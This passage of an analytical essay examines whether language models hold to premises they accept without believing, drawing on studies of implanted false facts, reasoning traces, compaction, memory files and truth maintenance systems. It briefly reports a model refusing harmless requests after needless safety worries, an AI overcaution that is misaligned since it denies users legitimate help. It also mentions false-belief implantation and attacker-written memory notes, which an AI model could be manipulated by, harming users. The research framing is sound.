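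In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called certain claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the prompt, the model did not believe the claims, which is how a context-bound attitude should behave. Labelling documents as false without asking for pretence had little effect, and models still came to believe all but the most absurd claims.

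Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and urged it to look for contradictions. The model switched between the false claim and the true one in at most 10% of traces. In one trace, it acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F. Belief and a premising policy both predict that the model will rarely switch, so this result doesn't help distinguish them.

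The vaccine delivery would be a better test because it gives a model a practical reason to plan on a departure time it doesn't believe. Researchers could record the activations as the model works out the arrival time and the driver's shift. If a probe for the expected departure still read 15:30 while every later step used 15:50, the model would be relying on 15:50 without believing it.

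## What models do with their own claims in unedited output

A model may respond differently to a sentence inserted into its trace than to one it generates itself, as happened in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments. Unedited output avoids this problem. It is weaker evidence about causes, because nobody can see what the model would have written without a given line, but it shows whether models stand by their claims, set suppositions aside and keep to their conclusions in normal use.

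### Defending an early wrong answer

The best-known result of this kind predates reasoning models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights contained a route between two cities. Every number was prime, and no such senator or route existed, so a model that answered wrongly would tend to support its answer with a false factor, senator or flight. The researchers then asked the same model about that supporting claim alone, in a new session.

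GPT-4 and ChatGPT both began more than 95% of their replies with yes or no, before any working. GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time and ChatGPT 60%. When GPT-4 wrongly answered that 10,733 was not prime, it gave the factorisation 3 × 3,577, which equals 10,731. In a new session, it correctly answered that 3 does not divide 10,733. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, because one mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

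The prime numbers are the weakest part of the evidence. A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so a model that tended to answer no to any divisibility question would appear to recognize its earlier error. The flights are more convincing because GPT-4's prompt included the full list both times, yet the model used a nonexistent flight in its answer and usually rejected that flight when asked about it separately.

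This resembles Ally's acceptance without belief in that GPT-4 writes as though 10,733 were composite and rejects its own argument elsewhere. It differs in that Ally adopted her premise for a purpose, while a wrong answer served no purpose of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also went beyond what its claim implied. Ally's premise allows her to conclude that someone else opened the safe, but not to invent a witness. Similarly, if 10,733 is not prime, some smaller number greater than 1 divides it, but it doesn't follow that 3 does.

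Zhang and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that training teaches models to continue a text consistently. These models cannot reliably tell in a single pass whether a large number is prime, so the first word of the answer is partly a guess. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is a justification of "no". If this explanation is right, GPT-4 would have been just as likely to justify "yes" if random sampling had produced that word instead.

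Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the error rate to 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT, as the explanation predicts. But 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a claim that it rejected separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, then used that false claim as a premise by choosing the nonexistent flight in the next step.

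### Later models

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so they have less reason to defend a hasty answer. But they still write steps that they reject when asked about them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models prove 300 results in a small formal language. Each inference lists up to five claims it is supposed to follow from, and a program checks it. The researchers took one invalid step from each proof with a logical error and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, rejected all 928 of these steps. They also gave counterexamples, so they weren't rejecting steps indiscriminately, and they rated most of the errors as trivial or easy to spot.

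In one proof, GPT-5.2 established "A16 or A15" and then inferred A15 from it. Every result in the set was provable, so the model was not defending an earlier wrong answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the demands of writing a long proof make models lose track of elementary logic. They suggest that mixing up similar labels explains some of the errors. Both explanations treat the errors as accidental, which weakens the comparison with Ally. If a model can write a claim by accident and later reject it, the rejection is poor evidence that the model had accepted the claim without believing it.

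Errors also cluster in ordinary prose. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long factual answers from open models. In models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size, although larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. In the largest model, the chance of an unsupported claim was 29% after a supported claim and about 50% after an unsupported one. Chakrabarti compared only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to account for differences in topic difficulty, but difficulty can also vary within an answer, since a model may know about a scientist's discoveries and nothing about her childhood.

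Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty about the next token jumps where a run of unsupported claims begins, then halves within a single token. Conditioning alone, without any acceptance policy, can lead a model to guess a birthplace and then write about it without hesitation, though this behavior also seems to fit Cohen's claim that acceptance is all-or-nothing. A place name that had a probability of 0.4 looks the same on the page as one that had 0.95, so the later text builds on the name regardless of how uncertain the model was when it chose it.

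Small doubts can grow within a trace as well. *AdvChain* (2025) examines harmless requests that a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused. Another model scored each step for helpfulness out of 5. Scores averaged above 4.5 at the start but often fell below 2 in the second half of a trace, after a needless worry about safety. The researchers looked only at traces that ended in refusal, so the scores were bound to fall eventually. The result shows how these refusals develop, but it doesn't show how often a passing worry leads to one.

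### Opening and closing a supposition

Traces also contain claims that the model marks as provisional, and what it does with them determines whether it satisfies the condition of status. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps of 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating questions. Human annotators developed the labelling scheme on 31 traces, and Gemini models then labelled the rest.

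The label "Assumption" covers premises that the text marks as not necessarily true, and any step that depends on an assumption falls within that assumption's scope. Lee and colleagues found 161 proofs by contradiction, in which later steps refute the assumption, and 2,514 places where a model worked through alternative cases one at a time. Together these patterns account for 41.9% of the assumptions.

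Many other assumptions have no obvious point at which the model should discharge them. One example in the annotation guide is assuming that a certain wavenumber in methane is around 3,000 cm⁻¹. A model that calculates with this figure may properly use it in the answer, as Bratman's builder uses his $58,000 in his budget. So failing to discharge an assumption is not always a fault, and the word "assume" can introduce an accepted premise as well as a supposition.

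The invented trace below starts from another of the guide's examples. The task is to show that no perfect square has the form 4n + 3.

| Line | Text of the trace | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that m² = 4n + 3. | Supposed |
| 2 | Then m² is odd, so m is odd. | Accepted under the supposition |
| 3 | Write m = 2k + 1. Then m² = 4k² + 2k + 1. | Accepted, then withdrawn at line 4 |
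| 4 | Wait, the middle term is 4k. So m² = 4(k² + k) + 1. | Accepted under the supposition |
| 5 | That leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, but m² was supposed to leave 3. | Accepted under the supposition |
| 6 | So no perfect square has the form 4n + 3. | Accepted outright; line 1 withdrawn |

By the end, the model has withdrawn the formula in line 3 because it was a mistake, and the supposition in line 1 because it led to a contradiction. The claim that m is odd lapses too, because it depended on the supposition. If the next part of the task were about squares in general and the model wrote "m is odd, so every square leaves remainder 1", the supposition would have leaked. The conclusion would be false, since 16 is a square and leaves remainder 0.

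Individual words don't reveal such a leak. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) has annotators treat "perhaps" and "what if" as signs that a step opens a new line of thought, and "thus" and "so" as signs of deduction. They must label each step by what it does, using the previous step only as context. They would therefore label line 2 an ordinary deduction, although it holds only if line 1 is true.

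How often models treat suppositions as established claims in ordinary traces is largely unknown, and Lee and colleagues call the evaluation of hypothetical reasoning underexplored. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof language offers partial evidence. It puts each supposition and its consequences in a block, and when the block closes, only a conditional remains ("if the supposition holds, then so does this"). One family of problems requires proofs with many such blocks nested inside one another. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved every result in it, while Claude Opus 4.5 proved 80% and GPT-5 proved 53%. The best models can evidently keep suppositions within their blocks when the notation marks where each one ends, which English mostly leaves the reader to infer.

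Models also rely on assumptions they never state. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a legal conclusion follows from a text, and finds that their most common error is accepting a conclusion that the text leaves open. They seem to fill the gap with assumptions the text doesn't support, while methods that use formal logic solvers often make the opposite error. Most disagreements among the human annotators were also about whether a conclusion followed or was left open. Unstated assumptions are hard to discharge because no "suppose" marks where they were introduced.

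### Doubts and corrections

Comments such as "looks good" and "this seems off" in a reasoning model's trace give some indication of whether a step is correct. In the mathematics and science traces that Lee and colleagues studied, 78.1% of steps with favourable comments were correct, compared with 66.2% of those with uncertain comments and 45.6% of those with critical ones. A critical comment is therefore a reason to check a step, though nearly half of the criticised steps were correct.

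Models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a completed answer about six times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the old one. The new version contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the old one. One would expect this of a system that revises its premises, and it matches how models recover from planted errors.

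Of all the incorrect steps in the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% had no written connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. But these connections come from reading the text. Lee and colleagues compared them with a causal measure, which blocks the model's attention to one step and records how much the probabilities of a later step change. The causal measure predicted the written connections little better than picking the nearest steps did. A claim that appears to rest on another in the trace may therefore not depend on it in the model's computation.

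### Several voices in one trace

When a model reconsiders a claim in its trace, the text can read like an argument between people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, tested this impression on 8,262 problems. They used a language model to look for signs of conversation in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and in the output of chat models built on the same base models. After controlling for the problem and trace length, they found that R1's traces were 21 percentage points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. For QwQ the differences were 38 and 34 points, and open conflict between perspectives was 29 points more common.

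The arguments appear to help the models solve problems. They were more frequent in R1's traces on harder problems. In a separate experiment, small models began to question themselves and shift perspective when they were rewarded only for accuracy and format. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a reasoning model simulates a group of people or a single mind that simulates a group.

While rewriting a sentence, R1 objected to one of its own versions: "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original." It resolved not to add new ideas. Later it noted that "cast" was weaker than "flung" and chose "hurled". If one voice proposed "deep-seated" and another rejected it, it is hard to say who held the premise that the word belonged in the sentence.

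Assigning it to the first voice doesn't help much. Nothing in a trace marks where one voice ends and another begins, so the boundaries depend on the reader's interpretation. A voice that lasts only two sentences is also too brief to have a policy. It makes more sense to treat the phrase as a proposal that the system never accepted and so isn't bound by.

No voice in this episode disputed the premise that the new sentence should keep the meaning of the old one. The objection to "deep-seated" and the later worry that "cast" is too weak both depend on it. An argument of this kind needs shared premises, and these are a better place to look for a premising policy than the disputed claims. Showing that the system treats this premise as its own commitment would still take an experiment, because the requirement may have come from the user's instructions.

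### Answers that depart from the trace

A trace may lack the kind of procedure a committee has for settling disputes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it is unclear how R1 reaches a final answer when its lines of reasoning contradict one another, and that the answer does not always result from the reasoning. R1 also revisits claims after expressing confidence in them. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), lists answers that contradict the trace as a characteristic failure of reasoning models.

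A contradiction between a trace's conclusion and the final answer is strong evidence against a premising policy. If the trace concludes that the van arrives in time but the answer is no, the model has dropped its conclusion at the one point where the user needed it. The persistence condition is easy to meet here, since the model had to keep the conclusion for only a line or two.

Other apparent mismatches are less serious. In Lee and colleagues' data, 6.0% of incorrect steps were part of the written argument for a correct answer. The model may have ignored the faulty step, but it may also have relied on it throughout, as when a slightly wrong departure time for the van still gives the right answer.

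A model can also keep to its reasoning but write it out incorrectly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a sound proof strategy, but its formal proof failed near the start because it grouped a series of "and"s incorrectly. On the set of simpler problems that included this one, its score rose from 60% to 94% when the checker ignored such slips. Most of its failures there were errors of execution, so counting every failure as a change of position would badly overstate how often the model abandoned its conclusions.

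### Accepting a claim and its negation

Acceptance in Cohen's sense requires consistency and closure. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested something close to this. They gave small open models a set of premises and asked two separate questions: whether a statement follows, and whether its negation follows. If p and q are the probabilities of answering yes to each question, the violation is

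v = max(0, p + q − 1)

A model that gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.8 to its negation has a violation of 0.7, because the two values add up to 0.7 more than 1. On 204 logic problems, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had a violation on every problem, averaging 0.698. Phi-2 had one on 79% of the problems, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had one on 37%.

Qwen2.5-3B did so on only 6%, mostly because it answered no to both questions. By the researchers' criterion, it reached a definite verdict on 7.4% of the problems. Answering no twice is correct when the premises leave the matter open, but the model did it almost as often when the premises settled the matter. A system can avoid contradicting itself by not reaching conclusions, so a low violation rate alone is not a sign of good reasoning.

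These results bear only indirectly on closure. They show that small models are bad at judging what follows from premises, an ability that closure presupposes. But the researchers supplied the premises, and a person can judge what follows from premises she does not accept, as a historian does when explaining the logic of a doctrine she rejects. The researchers also asked the two questions separately and required yes or no answers without a reasoning trace, so a model that contradicted itself did not do so knowingly.

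Arkoudas and Batzoglou come nearer to Cohen, because each proof contains intermediate results that the model has derived and then builds on. They hold that asserting something creates obligations. A model that writes a proof is obliged to endorse its steps when asked about them. They measure how well a model meets such obligations with an index of stability:

stability = 1 − ln(1 + 5r) / ln 6

Here r is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it rejects elsewhere. GPT-5.2 had 58 such proofs out of 300, so its r is 0.19 and its stability is about 0.62. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 161, so its stability is about 0.27. The formula penalises small inconsistencies heavily. The models rejected every invalid step the researchers showed them, so r here is just the share of proofs with a logical error.

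A direct test of closure would use premises from the model's own trace and examine what the model does with them in the same task. If a model has planned on a 15:50 departure and a two-hour drive, it should tell the customer to expect the van at 17:50 or change one of those figures. If it promised delivery at 17:30, it would violate closure, even if it answered correctly when asked separately what time a van arrives after leaving at 15:50 and driving for two hours.

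## How long a written claim lasts in deployed systems

Suppose the user who asked about the van later asks when the driver's four-hour shift ends, and the shift starts when the van leaves. If the model still relies on 15:30 as the departure time, the answer is 19:30. A policy about the departure time should cover this question too, but the trace that contained that time may be gone. The software around the model determines whether the model sees the trace again.

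### What happens to a trace after the answer

OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless. A model appears to remember a conversation because software sends the earlier messages back with every new one. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but a saved trace can't influence the next answer unless the software puts it back into the context.

At first, developers usually left the reasoning trace out of later turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the user's messages and the model's answers carry over while the reasoning is discarded. Under the stricter rules in DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model*, a request that included an earlier trace returned an error.

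The defaults have since changed. OpenAI now gives GPT-5.6 models the available reasoning from earlier turns, where a turn is everything the model does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists which Claude models keep earlier reasoning, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* gives the rules for the open-weight V4 model.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|
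| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Left out |
| GPT-5.6 | Included |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Left out |
| Later Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, all Fable and Mythos models | Included |
| DeepSeek V4, after a turn without tool calls | Left out |
| DeepSeek V4, after a turn with tool calls | Included; the developer must send it back |

Tool use is the main reason to keep a trace. A model that has written "15:30" may pause to look up the traffic, and it needs its earlier reasoning to continue the calculation when the result arrives. Anthropic therefore treats the whole sequence of calls and results as one turn and requires developers to return the reasoning unchanged until the turn ends. On its older models, that reasoning is removed when the next ordinary user message arrives, and the model processes the conversation without it.

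DeepSeek publishes a sample conversation in which a claim carries over to a second task. The user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026, and writes that tomorrow is 20 April. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model writes the same two dates and calls the weather tool without calling the date tool again. But the date tool's reply was still in the context, so the model could have worked out tomorrow's date from that again. If the user had asked about Guangzhou after midnight, the model would have needed to drop the date, but nothing in the text would have indicated this.

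A reasoning trace can disappear even with models that retain earlier reasoning. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning when a developer switches to another model family or to a less capable model, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes similar limits. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, Opus answers without it. When the conversation moves back, Fable can read its old reasoning again. If Fable's reasoning assumed a 15:50 departure and Opus then answered a question using 15:30, Fable would find both times in the conversation, 15:50 in its own reasoning and 15:30 in Opus's answer.

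Even when a system keeps the text, the model may not use it. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, lets developers choose whether a model sees reasoning from earlier user turns during training, and advises them to use the same setting when they run the model. A model that never saw earlier reasoning in training may not have learned to rely on it.

### The second question

If the software has removed the trace, the rest of the context determines whether 15:30 can still affect the model's answer about the shift.

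If the first answer was "Yes, the van leaves at 15:30 and should arrive at 17:30", the departure time stays in the visible conversation. If the answer was only "Yes, with half an hour to spare", the model could work back from 18:00, subtracting the half hour and the two-hour drive to get 15:30. If the prompt included a timetable, the model could find the time there directly. If the answer was a bare "Yes" and the model had obtained the timetable through a tool whose result is also gone, the departure time can't be determined from the context, and the model has to look it up again or guess.

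In most of these cases the model will probably output 19:30, and a user would see no sign that anything had been lost. Agreement between the two answers is weak evidence of a lasting policy, because we would expect it from any system that reads the same timetable twice.

The vaccine delivery, for which the model plans on 15:50, is a better test. The timetable alone won't lead the model back to that figure. It has to remember that a delay would be costly, decide again to allow a margin, and choose the same margin. Say that on each occasion it would choose 15:50 with probability 0.4, 15:45 with probability 0.35 and 16:00 with probability 0.25. If it chooses independently each time, the chance that both answers rest on the same figure is

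0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

so about two times in three the user gets an arrival time and a shift that don't fit together. With the 15:50 still in view, a model that had a policy should match almost every time. The difference between the observed rate of agreement and 0.345 would measure how much the earlier choice constrains the later one. For the ordinary 15:30, which the model might read correctly from the timetable 99% of the time, independent derivations would already agree in at least 98% of cases, and the same measurement would reveal almost nothing.

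Removing a trace does more damage to claims that a model accepts without believing than to claims it believes. The evidence for a belief is often still available, but it doesn't support a figure chosen for safety, and the trace may have been the only record of that choice.

### Whether deriving a claim again keeps the policy

A person can lose a premise in the same way. A dispatcher might decide on Monday to plan on 15:50 and entirely forget the decision by Tuesday. On Frankish's account, she no longer has the policy, so if she thinks the matter through again and settles on 15:50, she adopts a new policy with the same content.

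A dispositionalist would reply that a dispatcher who reliably plans on 15:50 whenever vaccine is on board has a policy whether or not she remembers adopting it, and that the same is true of a model whose training makes it choose that margin every time. But then what lasts is a general tendency to allow twenty minutes for fragile goods. When that tendency is compatible with several figures, as in the case with three possible departure times, a particular decision about this van would also have to last. Unless something records that decision, the dispatcher could switch to 15:45 on Tuesday if it looks equally sensible.

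If a model was asked only whether the van would reach the shop, it may have had no policy beyond that question. Losing the figure matters when the user has reason to think both answers belong to one plan.

A model without its trace may also misreport what it assumed earlier. If the user asks what departure time it assumed, a model that can see only the timetable and a "yes" will probably reply 15:30, even if it had used 15:50. The false report then stays in the conversation and can influence later answers. A person can misremember a decision too, but she can usually check her answer against some memory of making it, whereas the model has only what the software has left in the context.

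### Summaries

On long tasks, the model's text eventually exceeds the context limit, so developers use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. An example in Anthropic's *Context editing* reduces a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. The 15:50 then survives only if the model includes it in the summary.

The instructions for the summary affect what it keeps. One default prompt from Anthropic, used when compaction runs in the developer's own software, asks for decisions and the reasons for them, failed approaches, and promises to the user. The default in Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page written when Claude Opus 4.8 was current, is much vaguer and asks the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

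Consider three summaries of the same plan:

- "The van leaves at 15:50."
- "Plan on a 15:50 departure."
- "Plan on a 15:50 departure because a delay would spoil the vaccine; the timetable lists 15:30."

A model reading any of these could calculate the shift as 19:50. But the first makes a planning figure look like a fact, so if the user then asks for a best estimate of the departure time, the model has no reason to say 15:30. The second identifies the figure as a planning figure but omits the reason for it, so a message saying that the vaccine will travel by train instead gives the model no obvious reason to drop the margin. Only the third gives the model the information it needs to leave the figure out of a forecast and to stop using it when it no longer applies. A test that checked only whether the number was still present would give all three the same score.

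Small losses also add up. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping an assumption, and a long job needs five of them, the assumption survives with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The true rate could be higher, because an assumption that gets into one summary may be more likely to be kept in the next. The rate will also vary with the task. Anthropic considers this kind of compaction a poor fit for work that needs precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests writing a custom prompt when the default summary drops something needed later, and describes a method that keeps the most recent turns word for word. This advice doesn't measure how often assumptions get lost, but it comes from the company with the most experience running Claude.

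When the context fills, OpenAI's version passes forward an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens and isn't meant for people to read. A developer can't read the item to find out whether 15:50 is still in force, so she has to ask the model or see what it does.

A claim can also outlast the evidence for it. Anthropic offers a setting that clears the oldest tool results once the context passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent. If the timetable came from an early tool call, the setting removes it, but "15:30" may remain in a later answer. The software leaves a placeholder where the timetable was, so the model can detect the removal and look the timetable up again.

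The choice of software affects tests as well as products. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, has a compaction mode that clears old reasoning before it removes any tool results. When this mode is on, an agent may drop an assumption because Inspect cleared the text stating it, not because the agent is inconsistent.

### Notes and memory files

Agents can keep important claims outside the context by writing them to files, as they do with Anthropic's memory tool. When the tool is combined with context clearing, the model receives an automatic warning to save whatever it will need before the context reaches the limit. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also keeps an automatic memory and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it into the context, whichever limit comes first. An assumption on line 240 presumably has no effect until the agent opens the file.

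A note can restore an agent's policy in the same way it restores the forgetful dispatcher's. If she finds "Decided Monday: plan on 15:50" in her own handwriting, she again believes that she made the commitment. If she still wants to honour it, she meets Frankish's conditions, and the policy is restored. A scrap of paper with only "15:50" on it wouldn't be enough, since she might not recognise the number as the time she had decided to plan on.

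An agent has less evidence of who wrote a note it is reading, since the user, another agent or an attacker may have written to the same file. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy to each block of Claude's reasoning and uses it to verify that Claude produced the block, so a developer can't simply forge a line and send it back as the model's own. But Anthropic's servers do this check, not the model, and an ordinary text file has no such protection. If the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust a file, Anthropic advises developers to put it in the part of a message reserved for tool results. This gives the model a cue about how much to trust the text, though the developer has to sort the files correctly first.

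Even when a note is genuine, its reader may not be its writer. In its summary prompt, Anthropic tells the model to write so that "you (or another instance of yourself)" can resume the work. Similarly, if Ally falls ill during the trial, a colleague can read the case file and go on arguing from the client's innocence. The colleague is adopting this policy for the first time, but the defence has arguably kept the same premise throughout. With agents, too, it may be more accurate to attribute a lasting policy to the model, files and software together than to the model reading the notes.

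A researcher could test whether a note still governs what an agent does by having the agent record 15:50 with its reason, giving it fifty unrelated steps, compacting the context and then asking about the shift. In some runs she would change the note to 16:00 before the agent reads it. If the answer moves from 19:50 to 20:00, the agent is using the note. She would also ask for a best estimate of the departure time, which should be 15:30, and in other runs tell the agent that the vaccine is no longer on board. If the agent followed the note in every case, it would only be doing what the file says, but if it used the note for the plan, left it out of the estimate and stopped using it once the vaccine was gone, it would be doing most of what a policy requires.

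### Truth maintenance systems

Programs that keep track of their assumptions are older than language models. Jon Doyle described one in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). It works alongside a separate problem solver, which draws the conclusions. For every claim, the truth maintenance system stores one or more justifications, each of which can list claims that must currently hold and claims that must not. A claim is "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied and "out" otherwise. An "out" claim currently lacks support but isn't necessarily false.

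Here is the van in that form.

| Claim | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The timetable lists a 15:30 departure. | (given) | |
| 2. Today's departure differs from the timetable. | (no justification yet) | |
| 3. The van leaves at 15:30. | 1 | 2 |
| 4. The drive takes two hours. | (given) | |
| 5. The van arrives at 17:30. | 3, 4 | |
| 6. The shift lasts four hours. | (given) | |
| 7. The shift ends at 19:30. | 3, 6 | |

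Claim 3 is what Doyle calls an assumption, because the system's reliance on 15:30 depends partly on the absence of any reason to think that today is different.

A message then arrives saying that the depot has held the van until 16:15. The problem solver records the message as a justification for claim 2, so claim 2 comes in. Claim 3 therefore goes out, and claims 5 and 7 go out with it. The timetable and the lengths of the drive and the shift stay in because they didn't depend on the departure. The problem solver can then add the new departure time and derive that the van will arrive at 18:15, too late for the shop, and that the shift will end at 20:15.

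If the depot later explains that the message concerned another van, the system withdraws the message. Claim 2 goes out again, along with the figures based on 16:15. Claims 3, 5 and 7 come back in without any new calculation, because the system never deleted their justifications.

The system can also respond to a conflict between its conclusions. If a camera records the van at the shop at 16:50, the system traces claim 5 back through its justifications to the assumption it depends on, claim 3, and withdraws that assumption. Doyle calls this dependency-directed backtracking. The system withdraws a claim that contributed to the conflict instead of undoing the most recent step first.

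Such a program is built to retain claims and revise them, which a language model may or may not do. But like a spreadsheet, the program does not act on the news that the depot gates are frozen unless the problem solver connects it with claim 2. A language model will often make that connection unprompted, but unlike the program, it is not guaranteed to then correct both the arrival and the shift.

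Deployed systems do withdraw reasoning automatically in one situation, though by a much cruder rule. On Anthropic's newest models, if a developer changes an earlier message, all the reasoning after that point fails a check, and Anthropic either rejects the request or drops the reasoning. OpenAI has a similar rule from GPT-6.2 onwards. The rule is based on where reasoning appears in the text, not on which claims it depends on, so a developer who corrects the timetable at the top of a conversation can lose the model's reasoning about the drive and the shift as well as the departure. If she instead adds a message at the end saying that the van is late, neither company removes anything. The old 15:30 time and the reasoning based on it stay in the context, and the model has to work out which parts no longer hold.

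### Explicit records of commitments

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose keeping the record outside the model. Their scheme stores each claim in a fixed format, with the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence offered, the tests it has passed or failed, what is still missing and a verdict. Under its one operating rule, an agent may not save a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation unless a record with a verdict supports the change. They compare the record to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the aircraft but helps people find out what went wrong.

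Their example is a rescue during a flood. A model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but its own scores show that the situation is unlike its training data. The system therefore records the commitment as deferred and requests a drone observation. When the result arrives, the system adds a revised claim, withdraws only the part of the route that depended on the old one, and approves a different branch of the plan. This selective revision is close to what Doyle's program does with the van. The old claim stays readable in the record, so someone could later see that the team had relied on it.

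Chang and Chang offer the example as an illustration and leave the evaluation they specify for future work, so it isn't yet known whether agents with such records keep to their premises better than agents with ordinary notes. Part of their motivation is that a chain of thought is discarded as soon as the model gives its answer, which is no longer the default for GPT-5.6 or current Claude models. They also object that nothing in such a trace identifies its claims, evidence and verdicts in a form other software can check, and that objection still applies.

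Doyle's system and *TRACE* both depend on correct links between claims. In Doyle's system, the problem solver supplies a justification as it draws a conclusion. If a language model fills in the record, it may list the timetable as the basis for 15:30 when it copied the figure from a customer's message. The system would keep relying on 15:30 after the customer corrected the time. A model can also write a fully correct record and ignore it at the next step.

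*TRACE* deals with the second problem by having the surrounding software enforce the record. The parts of the agent may pass reasoning to one another only as records, and the software that approves plans acts only on those records. If the record fixes a 15:50 departure, a dispatch system built this way could refuse to send the customer a promise of 17:30 delivery, whatever the model had written in its trace.
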